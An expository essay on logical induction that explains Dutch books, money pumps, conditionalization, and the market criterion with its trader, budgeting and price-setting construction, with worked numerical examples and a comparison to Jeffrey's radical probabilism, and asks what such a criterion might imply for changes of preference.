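# Logical Induction's Market Criterion and Rational Change of Preference

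## Beliefs as prices, preferences as trades, and what exploitation means

Logical induction is a mathematical theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to statements of logic and mathematics, and revise them as it thinks. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the theory, treats these probabilities as prices in a market and imposes essentially one requirement: no trader that computes efficiently should be able to make unlimited money from the prices while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner can meet this requirement and still change its mind often, even when it has observed nothing new.

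Agents also change what they want. Philosophers and economists have long argued that some patterns of preference are irrational, using arguments closely related to the market requirement. Those arguments mostly concern fixed preferences, and it is much less clear what they imply about changes of preference. The topic here is whether a requirement like logical induction's could distinguish rational changes of preference from irrational ones. This question rests on two older ideas, the Dutch book and the money pump.

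### A probability as a price

Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s tied degrees of belief to betting. A share in a claim is a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An agent who gives the claim a probability of 0.6 regards 0.6 as the fair price of the share and will buy or sell at that price.

Suppose an agent prices both "it will rain tomorrow" and "it will not rain tomorrow" at 0.6. A bookie sells the agent one share of each for a total of 1.2. Exactly one share will pay out, so the agent gets 1 back.

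| Agent's net result | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Share in "rain", bought at 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Share in "no rain", bought at 0.6 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Both together | −0.2 | −0.2 |

This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose it money however things turn out. The agent also loses money if its prices add up to less than 1. If it prices both claims at 0.4, the bookie buys both shares for 0.8, and the agent must later pay out 1.

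The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a recipe for building a Dutch book against any prices that break the axioms of probability. Those axioms require that no probability be negative, that a tautology have probability 1, and that the probabilities of two incompatible claims add up to the probability that one or the other is true. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The argument needs the converse because if all prices allowed a guaranteed loss, the wish to avoid one would give no reason to obey the axioms.

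The sure loss is better read as a sign that the agent values things inconsistently than as a prediction that it will lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this reading defensible for the probability axioms. Two shares that are certain to pay 1 between them are worth 1, but this agent prices them at 1.2. The agent might not lose money, because it could decline to bet. It could even gain if a careless or generous bookie took the other side of every bet, which would hand the agent a sure 0.2. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book".

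### Preferences, utility and the pump

An agent prefers one option to another when it finds the first more desirable or more worth choosing. Decision theorists use lotteries to turn these comparisons into numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. One can vary the odds of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, and Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. This equals the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility weighted by its probability, 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1 = 3/4.

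The endpoints of the scale are arbitrary. If we put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4, and the traveller's preferences are unchanged. A probability of 3/4 can't be rescaled in this way, which matters to anyone who wants to trade in utilities as well as in claims.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility whenever its preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms. Demski, whose proposal to put utility itself on a market comes out of this tradition, lists them in a reference entry on the theorem:

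- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both A and B, in the same proportion, does not change which of them it prefers.

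In later work on geometric rationality, Garrabrant gives up the independence axiom. Of the axioms, transitivity has the best-known defence, the money pump. This is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than if it had not traded.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* illustrates the money pump with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for any swap that gets her a stamp she likes better. She enters a shop with A. The dealer gives her C for A and 10 cents, then B for C and 10 cents, then A for B and 10 cents. She now has A again but is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can start over. The pump requires that she can weigh stamps and money together and that, however much she has already spent, the next swap is always worth some further sum to her.

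A collector who knows that exactly three offers are coming can escape this version by looking ahead. She can tell that she would pay to get A back at the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with A and less money. She would rather stop at C, so she makes the first swap and refuses the second.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) answers with a different arrangement of offers. In the stamp example, the dealer first proposes that she pay 10 cents, keep A and leave. If she refuses, he offers her B for A at no charge. If she refuses that too, he offers her C for A at no charge. She could keep A for free by refusing all three offers. But she foresees that she would accept the last one, since she prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer therefore means ending up with C, and she prefers B to C, so she would take B. Refusing the first offer therefore means ending up with B,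 and she would rather pay 10 cents to keep A. Her foresight thus leads her to pay for a stamp she already had. Gustafsson grants that this first choice is sensible given her preferences. He objects to the cycle in those preferences, which prevents her from keeping A for free.

He also requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance and that the exploiter not rely on anything the agent doesn't know, because losing money to someone better informed isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. This condition seems minor in the stamp example, but it becomes the main difficulty once beliefs or preferences change.

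### One moment and two

The agent with prices of 0.6 and 0.6 is incoherent at a single time. It holds both prices at once, and the bookie can place both bets in the same minute. The money pump takes longer to run, but it also tests coherence at a single time, because *Money-Pump Arguments* holds the agent's preferences constant from the first offer to the last.

Now suppose the agent's prices are coherent every day but change from one day to the next. On Monday its price for rain on Friday is 0.6, and on Tuesday it is 0.4. A bookie who sells the agent a share on Monday and buys it back on Tuesday makes 0.2, whatever Friday's weather. But a change of mind alone doesn't make the agent exploitable, because the bookie can be sure of a profit only if he knows on Monday which way the price will move. If Tuesday's price had been 0.8, he would have had to pay 0.8 for a share he sold at 0.6, or keep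 an open bet on the weather.

The standard argument about revision over time has the same structure. Philosophers call it a Dutch strategy, because the bets come at different times but the bookie has the whole plan from the start. Its best-known version, which David Lewis constructed, defends conditionalization, the rule that an agent who learns E should adopt as its new probability for A its old probability for A given E. Suppose the agent gives E a probability of 0.5, gives A a probability of 0.8 if E is true, and has announced that on learning E it will move to only 0.6 for A. The bookie sells it three bets, each fair by its own present lights:

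- a bet that pays 1 if A and E are both true, for 0.4;
- a bet that pays 0.8 if E is false, for 0.4;
- a bet that pays 0.2 if E is true, for 0.1.

The agent has spent 0.9. If E turns out false, it collects 0.8 and is down 0.1. If E turns out true, the agent collects 0.2 on the third bet and sells the first back to the bookie for 0.6, the agent's new price. That totals 0.8, so the agent is again down 0.1.

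The argument depends on the agent announcing its plan. Had the agent kept its plans open and then moved to 0.9 on learning E, the bookie would have paid 0.9 for the first bet and the agent would have come out 0.2 ahead. As Bas van Fraassen pointed out, the bookie has no guaranteed profit unless the agent has committed in advance to a particular departure from the rule. The bookie cannot count on a change of mind that the agent did not plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument supports a narrower claim than conditionalization, which is that one should not plan to update in some other way.

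Even a foreseeable loss may not show that the agent is at fault now. David Christensen imagines someone who has just taken a drug that will convince him, an hour from now, that he can fly. Say his price for "I can fly" is 0.01 now and will be 0.99 then. A bookie who knows no more than he does can buy a share from him now, sell it back in an hour, and make a profit of 0.98. The man can foresee this and still be right to keep his price at 0.01, because his future opinion is worthless as evidence. Briggs treats the case as self-doubt rather than incoherence, while Huttegger considers it a real departure from consistency that may still be the most reasonable position available. On either view, the bookie's profit is a poor guide to which of the two opinions should be corrected. The same problem arises for preferences, because people can also foresee and deplore changes in their own tastes.

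### Changing one's mind by thinking

Conditionalization describes learning from observation, but people often change their minds without observing anything new. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running a program that the observer knows. She might be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss she didn't see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd and she hasn't worked it out. She can settle the first kind of doubt only by looking at the coin, but she can reduce the second, called logical uncertainty, by calculating.

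Standard probability theory does not allow this. If one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the 87,653rd digit is in fact a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it in the logician's sense, and the agent must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. It is sensible for an agent to price "the digit is a 7" at 0.1, since there are ten digits and no reason to favour any of them, but anyone who has run the program can then make a Dutch book against it. This bookie knows the digit, so he can buy at 0.1 for a certain gain of 0.9 if it is a 7, or sell at 0.1 and be certain to keep the money if it isn't. To be safe from every such bookie, an agent would have to know every logical truth already.

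The same worry applies beyond π. *Logical Induction* is also concerned with conjectures such as the twin prime conjecture, where mathematicians shift their confidence as partial results come in. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives a higher-stakes example in which a program has to estimate whether another program will cooperate with it, while proofs about the other program's behaviour are still arriving.

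Gustafsson's condition suggests the repair. The bookie who has computed the digit wins because he knows more than the agent, so his winnings are no evidence that the agent is irrational. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 had both called for a weaker Dutch book test along these lines. Garrabrant and colleagues supply one by admitting only traders that can compute their strategies in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n² or n³. A slower procedure might need 2ⁿ steps, which doubles the work each time n goes up by one. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough line between feasible and infeasible computations. In logical induction n is the number of the day, so a trader may compute for longer each day, but only at a polynomial rate of growth.

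The limit on traders is partly a matter of mathematical convenience, and the same paper notes that a stricter one would give a less capable reasoner that runs faster. "Exploit" also has a new meaning. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without bound, so it need not be certain of a profit on any given day.

If every change of mind could be exploited, a rational agent could never revise anything, but if none could, exploitability would not constrain revision at all, and any sequence of opinions would be acceptable as long as each was coherent at the time. Logical induction allows some changes of belief and rules out others. The reasoner's prices need not change by conditionalization on anything it has observed, but it may not keep making mistakes that an efficient trader could exploit.

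It is harder to say whether anyone can draw such a line for preferences, and we first have to separate two kinds of change. A collector who stops wanting stamp A because she learns it is a forgery has changed a belief, and the theory of belief covers her case. If she instead stops caring for A while knowing the same facts as before, her preference has changed. A trader who bets correctly on the digit of π will be paid once the digit is calculated, but it is not obvious what event would ever trigger a payout for a trader who bet that the collector's new taste was the right one.

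## The logical induction criterion, defined and worked through

A bet on a digit of π pays out once someone calculates the digit, but a bet on any other mathematical sentence pays out when someone proves or refutes it, which may take centuries or never happen. To say when a trader is beating the reasoner, Garrabrant and colleagues therefore needed a way to value the trader's holdings while most of its bets were still open.

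A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. Each of these terms has an exact meaning, and "exploits" is the most difficult.

### Proofs and the worlds they leave open

The deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …, where Dₙ contains the theorems proved by day n and no theorem is ever removed. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof at most n characters long. One can also picture a community of mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a public database.

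A world, written W, assigns every sentence the value 1 for true or 0 for false. Each new theorem rules out some worlds. On day n, the worlds that remain are those that make every sentence in Dₙ true and follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not", so if φ is true in a world, "not φ" must be false in it. Garrabrant and colleagues call these worlds propositionally consistent with Dₙ and write PC(Dₙ) for the set of them.

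Many of these worlds are mathematically impossible. If nothing in Dₙ settles whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, PC(Dₙ) includes worlds where it is a 7 and worlds where it isn't. One of these two kinds of world is impossible, but a reasoner who hasn't done the calculation can't tell which, so the definition keeps both until the deductive process eliminates one.

### Prices and trades

A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃, …, where Pₙ(φ) is the price on day n of a share in the sentence φ. Each price must be a rational number between 0 and 1. The definition includes no other constraints, so the prices of φ and "not φ" may add up to 1.2, and one day's prices need not resemble the previous day's. Any further constraint has to come from the traders.

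A trading strategy for day n is an order for shares together with the cash that pays for them:

Tₙ = c + ξ₁φ₁ + … + ξₖφₖ, where c = −(ξ₁Pₙ(φ₁) + … + ξₖPₙ(φₖ)).

Here ξ₁ is the number of shares in φ₁ that the trader buys, and a negative number means a sale. The cash term c is negative if the trader spends more on purchases than it receives from sales. Since the trader buys and sells at the day's prices, each trade has a net value of zero at those prices.

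The quantities ξ₁ to ξₖ are formulas that refer to prices up to and including day n, so the size of an order can depend on current prices. The formulas may use rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and division in which the divisor is always at least 1. These operations are all continuous, meaning that a small enough change in prices produces only a small change in the order.

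A strategy of this kind can profit from a pricing mistake without determining whether the sentence is true. Say the market prices φ at 0.5 and "not not φ" at 0.7 on day 5. One permitted strategy buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one, trading a number of shares equal to the price gap. Here it buys 0.2 shares of φ for 0.10 and sells 0.2 shares of "not not φ" for 0.14. The two sentences have the same truth value in every world that counts, so the holdings cancel out and the trader keeps 0.04.

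A trader is an infinite sequence of strategies (T₁, T₂, T₃, …), one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program, given n, writes out Tₙ in time polynomial in n. The program only has to write the formula, not calculate the prices that go into it. In the market that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, computing those prices can take vastly longer than any efficient trader's program is allowed to run.

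### What open bets are worth

By day n, a trader has a cash balance and a collection of shares, which together make up the sum T₁ + … + Tₙ. The value of this sum in a given world is the cash balance, plus 1 for every share the trader holds in a sentence that is true in that world, minus 1 for every such share it has sold.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of a day's orders that shows how this works. A trader buys 4 shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.90, sells 3 shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 0.05, and sells 1 share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 0.98. The net cost is 3.60 − 0.15 − 0.98 = 2.47. Suppose the deductive process has not yet produced even "1 + 1 = 2". Four kinds of world are then open:

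| World | Value of the shares | Value after the cost of 2.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2, Goldbach true | 4 − 1 = 3 | +0.53 |
| 1 + 1 = 2, Goldbach false | 4 | +1.53 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2, Goldbach true | −3 − 1 = −4 | −6.47 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2, Goldbach false | −3 | −5.47 |

When "1 + 1 = 2" enters the deductive process, the two bottom rows drop out. The trader's worst case rises from −6.47 to +0.53, even though Goldbach's conjecture is still open. This rise doesn't require any price to change.

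The criterion counts open bets as well as those that have paid out, because some sentences are never proved or refuted. Take two sentences φ and ψ such that Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither proves nor refutes φ or ψ alone. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 0.2 and 10 of ψ at 0.3, for a total of 5. Once "φ or ψ" is among the theorems, at least one of the two is true in every open world, so the shares are worth at least 10 and the trader is at least 5 ahead. If only payouts counted, the trader would have a permanent loss of 5, even though the market had underpriced the pair.

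The valuation also has to ignore current market prices, because it is part of a test of whether those prices are any good. If a trader buys a share at 0.4 and the price rises to 0.6, its worst case is still −0.4 until it sells.

### Exploitation

The definition of exploitation gathers all these valuations into one set, over every day and every world that is still open on that day:

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W ∈ PC(Dₙ) }.

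The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not bounded above. This means that some fixed sum limits its losses on every day and in every world open at the time, but no fixed sum limits its gains.

Consider a market in which the price of φ is 0.4 on odd days and 0.6 on even days, while the deductive process leaves φ undecided. A trader buys one share whenever the price is 0.4 and sells it at 0.6. The worst case is always that φ is false, since any share the trader holds is then worth nothing.

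| Day | Price | Trade | Cash | Shares held | Value if φ is false (worst case) | Value if φ is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | buys 1 | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | sells 1 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | buys 1 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | sells 1 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | buys 1 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | sells 1 | +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

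Each round trip adds 0.2 to the trader's wealth, whether φ turns out true or false. If the price keeps swinging forever, that wealth grows without limit, and 5,000 round trips bring in 1,000. Its lowest value is −0.4, on the first day. The set of values is therefore bounded below and unbounded above, so the trader exploits the market even if φ is never settled.

If the swings stop after day 6 and the price stays at 0.5, the trader makes no more trades and keeps its profit of 0.6. Its values on all days and in all open worlds lie between −0.4 and +1.0, so they are bounded above and the trader has not exploited the market. The same would be true if it had traded a million shares each time, since it would have made 600,000 after risking 400,000, and both figures are finite. A market can make any finite number of such mistakes, however much it loses on them, and still meet the criterion, but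 it cannot go on making them forever.

Exploitation has to mean limited possible losses as well as unlimited possible gains. Suppose the definition required only unlimited gains, and take a sentence that is never proved or disproved and always costs 0.5. After n days, a trader who buys one share a day is 0.5n ahead in the worlds where the sentence is true and 0.5n behind in the worlds where it is false. She would count as exploiting the market, and so would a trader who sells one share a day. Changing the price wouldn't help, because the buyer's and seller's possible gains each day add up to 1. At least one of them could therefore gain without limit, so no market could meet the criterion.

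A trader can also fail on this count while making money on every deal. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one that buys 10 shares cheaply and sells them at a profit, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. At the prices in the table, it would be down 4, 38, 378 and 3,778 after its first four purchases. Its total profit grows with each sale, but its worst-case loss also keeps growing, so it does not exploit the market. The trader in the table avoids this by never holding more than one share.

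### A sentence about its own price

The rule "buy a full share whenever the price is 0.4 or less, otherwise nothing" is not in fact a permitted strategy, because the order jumps from one share to none as the price crosses 0.4. Garrabrant and colleagues' proof that prices converge uses a smooth version. If H is the fraction of a share the trader already holds, its order for the day is

(1 − H) · low − H · high.

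"Low" is 0 at prices of 0.45 or more, rises steadily as the price falls, and is 1 at 0.40 or below. "High" is 0 up to a price of 0.55 and reaches 1 at 0.60. These thresholds make the trader behave as in the table at prices of exactly 0.40 and 0.60. At a price of 0.43, a trader with no shares buys 0.4 of a share. The trader's holding always stays between 0 and 1.

Smoothness is needed because the market's prices must account for what traders will do, which itself depends on the prices. This circularity causes a problem for a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price on a certain day is below 0.5. Such a sentence exists because the market is computable, so arithmetic can describe it, and Gödel's technique for building self-referential sentences can then be used to construct χ.

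If the price is below 0.5, χ is true and a share pays 1, so a buyer gains more than 0.5 per share. If the price is 0.5 or above, χ is false and a seller keeps the whole price. A trader whose trades could change discontinuously with the price could buy one share at any price below 0.5 and sell one at any other price. It would gain at least 0.5 whatever the price, and could repeat this the next day with a new sentence of the same type.

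Now suppose the trader is continuous. It buys a full share at 0.49 or below, sells a full share at 0.51 or above, and adjusts its order linearly in between, so it buys half a share at 0.495 and doesn't trade at 0.50. The market can set the price at 0.50, where χ is false and selling would be profitable, but the trader doesn't sell. Moving its turning point to 0.499 doesn't help, because the market can then set the price at 0.499, where χ is true and buying would be profitable, but the trader doesn't buy. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must have a price in between at which it does neither.

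Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely traders can see prices, so traders cannot react sharply to arbitrarily small differences. They argue that a market needs some restriction of this kind to have accurate prices for sentences about itself.

They also prove a result about a sequence of such sentences, one for each day. Suppose the nth sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.8. In any market that meets the criterion, that price approaches 0.8 as n grows. The sentence is true if the price is slightly below 0.8 and false if it is at or slightly above 0.8. If efficient traders could tell that the price would be below 0.8 more than 80% of the time, they could profit by buying at about 0.8, and if they could tell that it would be below 0.8 less often than that, they could profit by selling. The fraction of true sentences therefore keeps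 returning to near 0.8.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that the person will, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, give this very claim a probability below 80%. If she grows confident that the claim is true, she has reason to doubt that her probability will be below 80%, and if she grows confident that it is false, she has reason to expect that it will be. She ends up so close to 80% that she can't tell which side of it the scanner will show.

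### Building a market that passes

The main theorem is that for every deductive process, some computable market meets the criterion, and the proof gives an algorithm for constructing one. The algorithm must set prices that none of the infinitely many efficient traders can exploit. The proof first shows how to do this for a single trader, then combines all the efficient traders into one.

To defeat a single trader, a routine called MarketMaker reads the trader's strategy for the day before setting prices. Any provisional prices can be adjusted by raising each sentence's price by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lowering it by the number it would sell, while keeping the result between 0 and 1. Because the strategy is continuous, this adjustment is continuous too. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube into itself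 leaves at least one point unchanged, so some set of prices needs no adjustment.

At such prices the trader can't gain in any world, because for each sentence it makes no trade, buys at 1, which no payout can exceed, or sells at 0, for which it receives nothing. The trader in the table is a one-dimensional example. With no share in hand, it would buy 0.2 of a share at 0.44, so the adjustment raises that price to 0.64. At 0.50 it would buy nothing, so the price doesn't change. It also doesn't sell at 0.50 when it holds a full share, so MarketMaker could price φ at 0.50 every day and this trader would never trade.

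A fixed point may involve irrational numbers, which a computable price list can't contain, so MarketMaker searches through all finite lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n in any world. Such prices exist near the fixed point by continuity, and each list can be checked in finitely many steps because a day's strategy involves only finitely many sentences. The trader's total gain over all time is then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1.

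The next step is to combine all efficient traders into one. Their losses must be limited before their orders are added together, because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel out another's unlimited gains. A routine called Budgeter gives a trader a budget b and scales back its orders so that it can never be down by more than b in any open world. Suppose the budget is 1 and the trader is already down 0.6 in some world. It has 0.4 left there, so if today's order could lose 0.8 in that world, Budgeter cuts the order in half. A trader that has used up its budget in some open world stops trading, while Budgeter doesn't change the orders of a trader that would never have lost that much. Any trader that exploits the market has bounded losses by definition, so some whole-number budget is large enough to leave its orders unchanged.

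The theorems affect prices only through Budgeter, apart from whatever individual traders work out for themselves. If a trader with a budget of 1 buys a share of φ at 0.3, then until φ is proved or refuted, it has 0.7 left to spend in the worlds where φ is false. A proof of φ rules out those worlds and leaves the trader with 1.7 to spend, while a refutation leaves it with 0.7. Traders that correctly anticipate proofs can therefore place larger orders later, and those orders have more effect on prices.

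TradingFirm does the combining. It first needs a list of all efficient traders, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program runs in polynomial time. It therefore pairs every program with every polynomial and cuts the program off when it exceeds the number of steps that its polynomial allows. A program that runs out of time places no order that day. The resulting list contains every efficient trader at least once and no inefficient ones.

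TradingFirm brings in the kth trader on day k. It runs a separate copy of that trader for each budget b = 1, 2, 3, … and gives each copy the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. A copy with budget b can lose at most b, so the weighted losses of all the copies add up to at most 2. If any one copy gains without limit, the firm does too, because it receives a fixed fraction of that copy's gains. For example, the third trader's copy with a budget of 5 has a weight of 1/256. When that copy has gained 1,000,000, it has earned the firm about 3,906, and the other copies can have lost the firm at most 2. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm does too.

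Each day, TradingFirm outputs its combined strategy and MarketMaker sets prices in response. Some traders may still buy what others sell at those prices, but for any price strictly between 0 and 1, their weighted orders nearly cancel. The firm's total gain stays below 1, so the firm does not exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does.

Garrabrant and colleagues contrast this with the usual ways of combining expert advice, in which each expert makes predictions and the combined forecast favours those that have done well. A trader need not make predictions. It has access to the combined prices and can correct a single flaw in them, such as a gap between the prices of φ and "not not φ", without any information about what φ means.

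### Running time

The algorithm is computable but far from practical. MarketMaker finds prices by brute-force search through lists of rational numbers, and the trading strategy it must price against grows larger every day. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time, because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices, but they call the performance "abysmal". They offer the construction as a theoretical model. Its counterpart for empirical prediction is Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which considers every computable hypothesis about a stream of data and can't be computed.

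A faster algorithm would still face a limit that applies to every market meeting the criterion, provided the underlying theory can describe computations. The price of each theorem eventually approaches 1, but no computable rule can tell in advance how long this will take. Suppose there were a rule that, for every sentence and every margin, named a day after which the price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence was a theorem. One could then find out whether any given sentence was a theorem by running two searches side by side:

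- One search looks for a proof of the sentence, and succeeds if it is a theorem.
- The other looks for a margin and a day past the rule's deadline on which the price is still too low. It succeeds if the sentence is not a theorem, because the prices of such sentences approach a limit below 1.

One of the two would always finish, and the result would be a general method for deciding what is provable, which is known to be impossible. Logical induction's guarantees therefore concern what happens eventually. Two markets can both meet the criterion even if one takes immensely longer than the other to reach sensible prices on a given sentence.

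The algorithm also has no mechanism for concentrating on a chosen question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and the sentences that bear on it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the theory, that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent. They leave open whether someone could find a more principled account of the individual steps. The criterion constrains the whole history of prices, so we can't use it to judge whether a particular change from one day to the next was a good one.

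### How the criterion compares with the Dutch book

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, calls the criterion a weak "no Dutch book" condition. It is weaker than the classical condition because it allows any finite loss and applies only to efficient bookies.

The two tests differ in how large a loss counts as failure. Under the classical test, an agent that prices a claim and its negation at 0.6 each fails because a bookie can collect a sure 0.2 from it. Under the logical induction criterion, a market could quote the same prices for a million days, lose 200,000 to a trader who sells it one share of each every day, and still pass if it then corrected the error permanently.

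A trader can know the 87,653rd digit of π and still fall within the limit on computing power, because some very short program simply contains the answer. If the market's price for the correct digit stayed at 0.1 forever, that trader would exploit it. But the criterion allows the reasoner to lose a finite amount, so it can price the digit at 0.1 until it finishes the calculation and then correct the price. The computing limit matters when there are infinitely many questions, for instance when each day brings a bet on a much later digit of π than the day before. No program can contain infinitely many separate answers, so a trader has to calculate them. If no efficient method picks out the right digits, the market can keep pricing each possibility at about 0.1.

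In one respect, the criterion is stricter than the classical test. Suppose the price of a sentence is 0 every day and the deductive process never refutes it. The classical test counts only certain losses, and the agent loses nothing if the sentence is false, so a bookie can't guarantee himself a profit. But a trader can take a free share every day at no risk, and in the worlds where the sentence is true, its holdings grow by 1 a day without limit. This exploits the market even if the trader never collects anything, because "unbounded above" refers to gains that remain possible.

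The definitions can also apply outside mathematics. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the framework needs a stock of basic claims that can be true or false, a language for combining them with "and", "or" and "not", and a process that asserts things about them over time. If the claims concerned the pixels of a webcam image, for example, the market would learn to predict the video feed. Preferences fit less easily, because it is unclear what process would assert that a preference is true. However, the trader who bought at 0.4 and sold at 0.6 made unlimited money from a sentence that never settled, so a market can be exploited even on claims whose truth is never decided.

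## Which changes of belief the criterion allows

David Lewis's bookie made a sure profit from an agent that had announced it would depart from conditionalization. Conditionalization is also called Bayesian updating, and a strong reading of the argument is that every rational change of belief must be a Bayesian update. Demski examines this doctrine in *Radical Probabilism*, an essay on the ideas behind logical induction, and splits it into five assumptions:

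- A rational agent has different beliefs at different times.
- At any one time, its beliefs obey the axioms of probability.
- Only observations give it reason to change them.
- Once it has observed something, it is certain of it.
- Observing A leaves every probability conditional on A as it was.

The last two assumptions imply Bayes' rule. P denotes the old probabilities and P′ the new ones. After the agent observes A, P′(A) = 1, so P′(B) = P′(B | A), which equals P(B | A) by the last assumption. The third assumption then rules out any other kind of change.

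The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who began developing his view in the 1950s, kept the first two assumptions and dropped the other three. He called his position radical probabilism and the older one dogmatic probabilism. Demski's version replaces those three with a single requirement that no one can make a Dutch book against the agent.

Lewis's Dutch book argument for Bayes' rule doesn't apply to an agent that can't foresee its own update. Lewis's bookie has to know in advance how the agent will update, and a fair bookie knows nothing that the agent doesn't.

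### Rigid and fluid updates

Suppose a merchant looks at a piece of cloth in poor light and her probability that it is red rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A dogmatic probabilist will insist that she must have observed something with certainty that explains the 0.8. Jeffrey doubted that anyone could say what it was. He proposed a rule for the case where the probability of A moves to some new value c short of 1:

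P′(B) = c · P(B | A) + (1 − c) · P(B | not A).

The merchant gives the cloth a 0.9 chance of selling tomorrow if it is red and a 0.4 chance if it isn't, so her probability of a sale rises from 0.65 to 0.80. Demski calls this update rigid because the conditional probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 stay fixed. Bayes' rule is the special case in which c is 1. If an agent knows how it will update but may be uncertain of what it saw, the Dutch book argument supports rigidity but no stronger requirement.

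In a non-rigid update, which Demski calls fluid, the conditional probabilities change as well. Say the merchant thinks through what she already knows about tomorrow's customers that evening, and lowers her probability of selling a red cloth from 0.9 to 0.6. Her overall probability of a sale falls to 0.56, although she has learned nothing new about the cloth. She couldn't have foreseen this without doing the thinking. Demski takes fluid updates seriously mainly because of logical uncertainty, and he finds it remarkable that Jeffrey took them seriously without that reason.

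One can always redescribe such a change afterwards as a Bayesian update. Bayes' rule gives a move from 0.5 to 0.6 for evidence that is one and a half times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Jeffrey and the computer scientist Judea Pearl both used such "virtual evidence", for example to take in the verdict of an expert who reports a conclusion without the data. But if we work out the ratio from a change that has already happened, the agent did not use the rule to make it. This is the case for a logical inductor (a market that meets the criterion) when MarketMaker sets its prices. MarketMaker searches for prices at which the traders' orders nearly cancel, and nobody could have looked up the matching evidence beforehand.

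Jeffrey's theory still rules out one change, raising a probability from 0, but logical induction allows it. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct lists only finitely many sentences each day and prices all others at 0, so prices routinely rise from 0 when sentences first appear on the list.

### What the traders still rule out

The remaining constraints are theorems about every market that meets the criterion. For each constraint, there is a trader that would exploit a market that violated it.

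For every sentence φ, the price Pₙ(φ) converges to a limit as n grows. If it didn't, it would keep crossing some pair of levels forever, and a trader like the one that bought at 0.4 and sold at 0.6 would exploit the market. The two levels are written into the trader's program, so it doesn't have to predict the swings. The criterion covers every efficient trader, including one with suitable levels. The limiting prices also obey the axioms of probability, even if the prices on each day do not.

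An older-style bookie could not use this strategy, because he might buy at 0.4 and never see a price of 0.6. Demski concedes that convergence therefore needs another proof in Jeffrey's setting, where a bookie knows the agent's present beliefs but not its future ones and must be certain of a profit. He refers readers to one by Sandy Zabell.

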